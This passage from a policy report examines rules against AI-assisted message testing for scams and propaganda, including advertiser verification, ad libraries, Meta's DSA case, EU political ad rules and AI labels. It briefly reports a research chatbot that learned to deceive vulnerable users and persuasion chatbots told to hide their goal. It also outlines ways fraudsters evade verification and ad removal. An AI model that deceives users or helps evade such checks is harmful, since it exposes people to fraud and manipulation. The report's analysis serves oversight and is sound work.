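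The campaign can recover part of this loss by testing fewer variants on more people each.

| Limit | Variants tested | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.0 |
| At most 10 variants | 10 | 1.5 |
| At most 10,000 responses | 100 | 0.9 |
| At most 10,000 responses | 15 | 1.2 |
| Platform adds a random error of about 2 points to every result | 100 | 1.1 |

A cap of ten variants reduces the gain the least, because the first ten bring most of it. Random errors that the platform adds to the reported results are harder to avoid, since showing a variant to more people doesn't shrink them. But if the platform draws a new error for each ad, the campaign can run every variant as four separate ads and average the results, which halves the added error and brings the gain back to about 1.5 points.

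These figures are for a sender who depends on the platform's reports. A fraudster doesn't need them, because he can give each variant its own link, phone number or cryptocurrency wallet and see which one brings in money. The platform's delivery algorithm also works without them, because it uses the clicks and purchases it observes, whether or not the advertiser sees them. An advertiser who uploads 100 ads and gets no report may still have most of his budget go to the ads that draw the most responses. Limits on reporting therefore mainly affect campaigns and propagandists who want to choose the best message themselves, and who already had the poorest measurements.

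### Rules for using AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit fraud and covert influence operations, look for signs of them in how customers use their models, and close the accounts they catch. The companies' reports show that this works in some cases, but outsiders cannot tell how many operations they miss. They can also detect an operation late, as with the dating-app studio, whose personas had already chatted with thousands of people.

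Banning an AI model's user does little if he has already generated the messages he needs. A fraudster with 10,000 finished ads, for example, keeps them when he loses his account. A ban does more against a chatbot, which needs the model for every reply and stops working until the operator finds a replacement.

A sender banned from one model can easily find another. Some operators already use models from several companies, and nobody can cut off a sender who runs an open model on their own computer. Even a small open model can write persuasive messages. Strict rules also hurt honest users, because a fraudster's request for 40 fundraising emails can look exactly like a river charity's.

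### Advertiser verification

Anyone with a user account can buy most kinds of ads on Meta's platforms, so a banned advertiser can return under a new name. A platform can make this harder by verifying advertisers' identities before they run any ads. Verification doesn't limit how many messages an advertiser can test, but it makes each new account harder to set up and lets the platform ban a person instead of an account.

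Google began introducing verification for all advertisers in 2020 and had covered more than 90 percent of them by 2025, according to the Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management. Meta verified all advertisers only where the law required it. In internal documents, Meta estimated that verifying everyone would cost about $2 billion and that it could lose up to 4.8 percent of its revenue from advertisers it would have to block. According to the documents, Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks.

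Taiwan has the best before-and-after figures. Its fraud law took effect on July 31, 2024, and the government then designated four foreign ad platforms that had to comply, according to *Taiwan* by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Regulators told Meta it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

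| What fell | Reported decrease | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads immediately after verification, Taiwan and Singapore | Up to 29% | Meta's internal tests |
| Investment scam ads in Taiwan | 96% | Taiwan's government |
| Ads impersonating someone in Taiwan | 94% | Taiwan's government |
| Cases of fake-investment fraud in Taiwan, and money lost | Over 70% | mashdigi, alongside Meta's account |

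The 29 percent is the best estimate of the effect of verification alone. Over the same period, Taiwan also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a portal for reporting them, and set up partnerships to detect scams. If verification removed 29 percent of investment scam ads, the other measures and the threat of fines would have had to remove about 94 percent of the rest to reach the government's figure. The two sources may also count different ads.

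Scammers are still trying to place ads. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in September 2026 that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam ads there since March 2024, about 12,600 a day, and had disabled more than 40,000 accounts that placed them. That averages about 270 ads per account, enough for extensive testing if the ads differed.

Some of the fraud also moved to other countries. In Meta's experiments, when the company blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its algorithm showed the same ads more often elsewhere. According to one document, the harm would move along with the revenue. A national rule can therefore protect a country's residents while exposing people in other countries to more fraud.

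For an article in the Taipei Times (2025), a Reuters reporter got access to several Meta ad accounts and prepared a test scam. The reporter could not target Taiwan or Singapore, but could target the US, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil.

Fraudsters can get around verification by hacking verified accounts or paying people for their identities. If an identity costs $200 and each victim loses $136, as in the phishing study, two victims cover the cost. But a fraudster who wants to spread his variants over 25 accounts would have to spend $5,000 before running any ads. The burden on an honest advertiser is small. A vendor that works with Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, which the platform would presumably pay or pass on.

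### Limits on audiences and personal data

A minimum audience size keeps a sender from aiming an ad at one person or a handful of people, although he can pad a short list with people he doesn't care about. The rule hardly affects the search for a message that works on everyone, because a useful test needs hundreds or thousands of people per variant. The river charity would lose little under this rule, unless it wanted to reach only the 30 anglers at one village pond.

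Limiting how many people a new advertiser can reach is more promising, because it cuts the number of responses. Google restricts ads from new accounts to keep fraudsters from using them for mass advertising, according to another page by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. No published figures show how much fraud this prevents. The restriction also slows down honest newcomers, and fraudsters can get around it by waiting for their accounts to age or buying old ones.

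A cap on how many variants each account can run is easy to evade with more accounts. The maker of CrushAI ran its 87,000 ads from at least 135 pages, so a limit of 100 ads per page would still have allowed it at least 13,500 ads.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also forbids platforms to target ads by profiling people on sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions, or to show minors ads based on profiling. These bans probably reduce persuasion very little, since messages tailored to a profile are rarely more persuasive than good generic ones. They may do more to stop a sender from finding people who are easy to exploit, although the delivery algorithm can partly undo this protection by selecting such people itself.

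Limits on personal data also make it more expensive for honest businesses to find customers. Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated this added cost for the loss of data from advertisers' own websites.

### Delayed reports and blocked email tracking

A platform can report results late, or only as totals for large groups. Apple's system for measuring app ads does both, to protect users' privacy. A three-day delay barely affects an ordinary A/B test, but a bandit algorithm would keep sending weak variants in the meantime. A scammer who relies on the platform's figures might learn nothing if moderators usually delete his accounts within two days.

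Email senders count opens with a tiny invisible image. When a recipient opens the email, her mail program downloads the image and the sender's server records the download. Since 2021, Apple's Mail app has offered to download such images in the background, whether or not the recipient reads the email. Suppose half the recipients use this feature and two subject lines have true open rates of 20 and 24 percent. The sender then sees rates of 60 and 62 percent. By the standard sample-size formula, he needs about 9,300 people per subject line to detect the difference, up from 1,700.

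A sender who can recognize the automatic downloads can ignore them and test on everyone else. Senders can also count clicks or payments, which the feature doesn't hide. The river charity judges its emails by the gifts they bring in, so it would lose little, although it could no longer easily tell which subscribers had stopped reading.

### Ad libraries

A public ad archive lets other people see that a sender tested several versions of an ad and kept the most effective one, though it doesn't prevent this. The DSA requires very large platforms to keep every ad in such an archive for a year after it last ran, with the advertiser's name, the main targeting criteria and the number of people it reached. A researcher could use these records to find, for example, 40 variants that started together and the one that kept running.

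An ad archive can reveal a message test only if it keeps the losing variants. In the US, Meta removes commercial ads from its library when they stop running, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*. Testers stop the losing variants first, so only the winner remains visible.

Meta has also changed what regulators find. When Japan was considering mandatory verification, Meta's staff identified the keywords people used to find scam ads in the library, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. According to the internal documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because it also removed the ads from the platform. The deletions may have served both purposes, but once a platform cleans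 up the results of particular searches, those results no longer show how common scams are.

Ad libraries have a drawback for honest advertisers, whose competitors can see which ads they keep running. Fraudsters can use the same information. If a scammer has run an ad for three months, it probably makes money, so another fraudster can copy it without doing any tests.

### The Commission's case against Meta

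The DSA also requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had failed to do this for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission's investigation found millions of such ads with billions of views in the EU.

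According to the Commission, Meta didn't properly assess the scammers' tactics, such as AI-generated videos in which public figures seem to recommend an investment. The Commission also says Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post many scam ads, often automatically, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. It wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for example through verification, and to exchange warnings with banks. Banks can help because they see payments, which scammers use to measure success.

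Meta rejects the findings "flat out," according to a statement by Stone quoted in *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026). He pointed out that the findings are preliminary and that Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent before anyone reported them. Somebody reported the other 8 percent, almost 13 million ads, before Meta removed them. An ad can also reach many people before anyone reports it, so the 92 percent figure doesn't show how much money the scammers had made, or how much they had learned, by the time Meta removed the ads.

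The consumer organization BEUC, which had given the Commission evidence, says Meta rejected nearly 43 percent of reports about illegal ads (*Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, BEUC, 2026). BEUC wants the Commission to investigate TikTok and Google too.

Meta can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $9.9 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. By Meta's estimates, verifying all advertisers could cost about the same in the first year, with $2 billion for the checks and up to $7.9 billion in lost revenue. A single fine might therefore not make verification the cheaper choice, but the Commission can also impose daily penalties on a company that doesn't comply.

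### Political ads in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising took full effect on October 10, 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU*, platforms must label political ads and disclose who paid for them and how much, which election or issue they concern, and how the sender targeted them. Using personal data for targeting requires explicit consent. Such rules would let voters see that a campaign was sending different messages to farmers and tenants.

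The two largest sellers of online ads stopped selling political ads in the EU instead. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024, and Meta followed in July 2025 (PPC Land, 2025). In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties". *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (2026), a study by Bressanelli and Bernardi for the European Parliament, partly supports this complaint. It found that the broad definition of political advertising creates legal uncertainty and may encourage companies to avoid risk.

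After the withdrawal, most political ads disappeared from the campaign for Hungary's April 2026 election, according to the Hungarian research institute Political Capital (2026), but many got through. In January, 14 candidates of the governing party Fidesz placed 181 ads on Facebook, and Meta removed only 19 of them as political (SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*). The others avoided explicit party branding. EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, reports that political ads also often ended up in unrelated categories such as Business, Finance or Autos.

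Removing ads one at a time didn't work well either. For *The Enforcement Gap*, Alliance4Europe followed a Facebook page that promoted five AI-generated videos with 121 paid ads between February 20 and April 10. Meta recognized all 121 as political and removed ads individually. In 96 percent of cases, the page published the same content as a new ad by the next day. Five videos are a small test, but a sender could use the same method to keep a winning message running. According to Tech Policy Press, one candidate in Cyprus continued to advertise after 19 violations, and Meta seemed to judge each ad without checking whether the buyer was a candidate.

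The withdrawal also made the remaining ads harder to study. EDMO found that researchers could see what an ad had cost only after Meta removed it as political. Arning concludes in *To Ban or not to Ban?* that banning political ads made them harder to find but did not eliminate them. The EU had wanted voters to see who was trying to influence them, but voters now see less of that information for ads that evade the ban.

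### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a harmful way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

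The first ban covers systems with a manipulative effect as well as those with a manipulative aim. A company could therefore break the law if its chatbot learned to deceive vulnerable users, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did, even if nobody at the company intended the deception.

Most message testing falls outside the ban. If an ad moves opinion by a point or two, it is almost impossible to show that it caused any particular person significant harm. The ban clearly covers many scams, but fraud was already a crime, and scammers working from a compound in Myanmar have little reason to fear a European regulator. The ban matters more for companies with offices and money in the EU.

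### Labels on AI content

The AI Act's labelling duties have applied since August 2, 2026, although systems already on the market had a four-month grace period. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI. Companies that offer generative models must mark the output in a way that software can read, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it visibly. Text needs a visible label only if it informs the public on matters of public interest and nobody has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. Most tested ad copy therefore needs no label. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

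For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and had experts examine 500 of them. They also uploaded content from ten popular AI tools to test whether the platforms would recognize it. The table combines their results with two American counts.

| What researchers checked | How much of it had a label |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes about sensitive topics such as elections | 33% |
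| Uploaded AI content with standard machine-readable marks | 61% |
| AI-made videos in the 2026 US midterm campaigns | Less than 30% |
| Commercial ad files on Meta that a detector flagged as AI | 2 of 3,379 mentioned AI in the ad text |

The campaign figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political ads. By October 11, it had found 220 AI-made videos backed by more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). In September, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) explained that it finds such videos partly by searching for AI disclaimers. This makes labelled videos easier to find, so the true share without a label may be higher.

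The last row is less reliable. It comes from Resemble AI, which sells detection software and used its own product to scan 37,768 ad files. If that product wrongly flagged 5 percent of real pictures, up to about 1,900 of the 3,379 flagged files would be false alarms. Many of the rest may not have needed a label under any law.

Even when an ad has an AI label, the label can be hard to find. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Google puts its general AI disclosure behind a three-dot menu and shows it on the ad itself only in places such as the EU, India and New York. Researchers at Brookings had to look through political ads by hand for a small gray line reading "digitally created" because the exportable data didn't include the label.

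### Do labels make messages less persuasive?

Labels that only disclose the use of AI don't seem to weaken adaptive selection. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92 percent of the people who saw a label believed it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise found that labels lowered ratings of accuracy but had limited effects otherwise.

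*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most useful experiment, because it tested another kind of disclosure besides an AI label. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including which position it would defend and that it should hide its goal.

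The AI label probably failed because 98 to 99 percent of people knew they were talking to a chatbot even without it. A label might matter more in a news feed, where people can't easily tell who wrote something. The instructions gave people new information, and those who saw them argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and considered the campaign's methods less acceptable.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal together, so it is unclear which made the difference. They also chose issues on which people had been easy to persuade. Still, the result suggests that lawmakers have required the less useful disclosure. Lawmakers could require a campaign to reveal its chatbot's goal, and a regulator could check this against the chatbot's instructions, but a fraudster would leave the disclosure out.

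### Rules in the US, Britain and Asia

The US has no general law on testing messages or verifying advertisers. Fraud and deceptive business practices are illegal no matter how the sender wrote the message, but federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what others publish on them. Most of the newer rules concern AI in political ads. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed such rules, usually requiring a disclaimer on deepfakes (*AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, 2026). The *AI Ads Act* (2026), introduced in the US Senate in July, would extend an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation in campaigns to AI content.

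States are only beginning to enforce these laws. New York requires political communications to disclose the use of AI, but an ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, showed AI-generated versions of two Democratic politicians without a disclosure. The state's Democratic Party filed a complaint in August, as Goldin (2026) reports in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. Oregon was investigating a former congressional candidate over a series of videos he posted, according to OPB (2026). He had already lost his primary by then, so any penalty would come too late to affect that election.

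Britain requires online political ads to name whoever is responsible for them, but it puts less pressure on platforms over fraud. Reuters compared Britain, where Meta risked no financial penalty for running scam ads, with Australia, where failing to detect them can cost it up to A$50 million.

Some Asian governments have gone further on verification. Singapore has given Facebook, Instagram and TikTok until January 31, 2027, to verify their advertisers and block unlicensed financial ads, with fines of up to S$1 million (Chee, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers' identities under new Singapore code*, 2026). Taiwan has threatened fines of $180,000 per ad, which could add up to far more. Japan did not introduce the verification rules that Meta had feared, and Hong Kong adopted only a voluntary charter that Meta's staff had helped to draft. China requires labels on AI-generated content.

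### Free speech, small campaigns and privacy

Rules about political messages can restrict legitimate speech. A law against deceptive deepfakes may also restrict satire, and in 2024 a federal judge blocked most of California's law because it probably violated the First Amendment. This objection is much weaker against verification or limits on feedback, which apply to every advertiser regardless of what the ad says. A sender's right to speak doesn't imply that a platform must tell him which of his 100 variants worked best.

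Platforms that ban all political ads hurt people the law never meant to restrict. Philea (2025), an association of European foundations, points out that Meta's ban covers social issues such as health, the environment and civil rights, while the EU regulation was not aimed at charities' donation appeals or petitions. The river charity might therefore be unable to advertise its campaign against pollution. Unknown candidates also have fewer ways to introduce themselves.

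But ads often favor those who already have power or money. In the nine months before the ban, Hungarian government agencies, Fidesz politicians and organizations close to them paid for 87 percent of the €10.6 million spent on the Google and Meta ads that Political Capital examined in *The Houdini Ads*. An article by the Dutch research program AlgoSoc argues that a ban could reduce this advantage, and points to a correlation between parties' share of ad spending and their share of the vote. Popular parties also raise more money, so the correlation doesn't show that the ads won votes. Verification is better for small campaigns than a ban, because an honest newcomer only has to pass the check once.

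Verification creates a privacy risk because platforms have to collect identity documents, which hackers could steal or governments could demand. A platform can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by publishing only the names of organizations and deleting documents after the check. Where anonymity protects people from their own government, as it may for an activist in an authoritarian country, mandatory verification may do more harm than good.

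Privacy rules can also hide message testing from the people who investigate it. If a platform reports only rough totals to everyone, a propagandist learns less, but so does a researcher looking for 40 variants from the same sender. The DSA already allows vetted researchers to request internal data from very large platforms, so a platform could show them the full record of a test and give the advertiser only a delayed summary.
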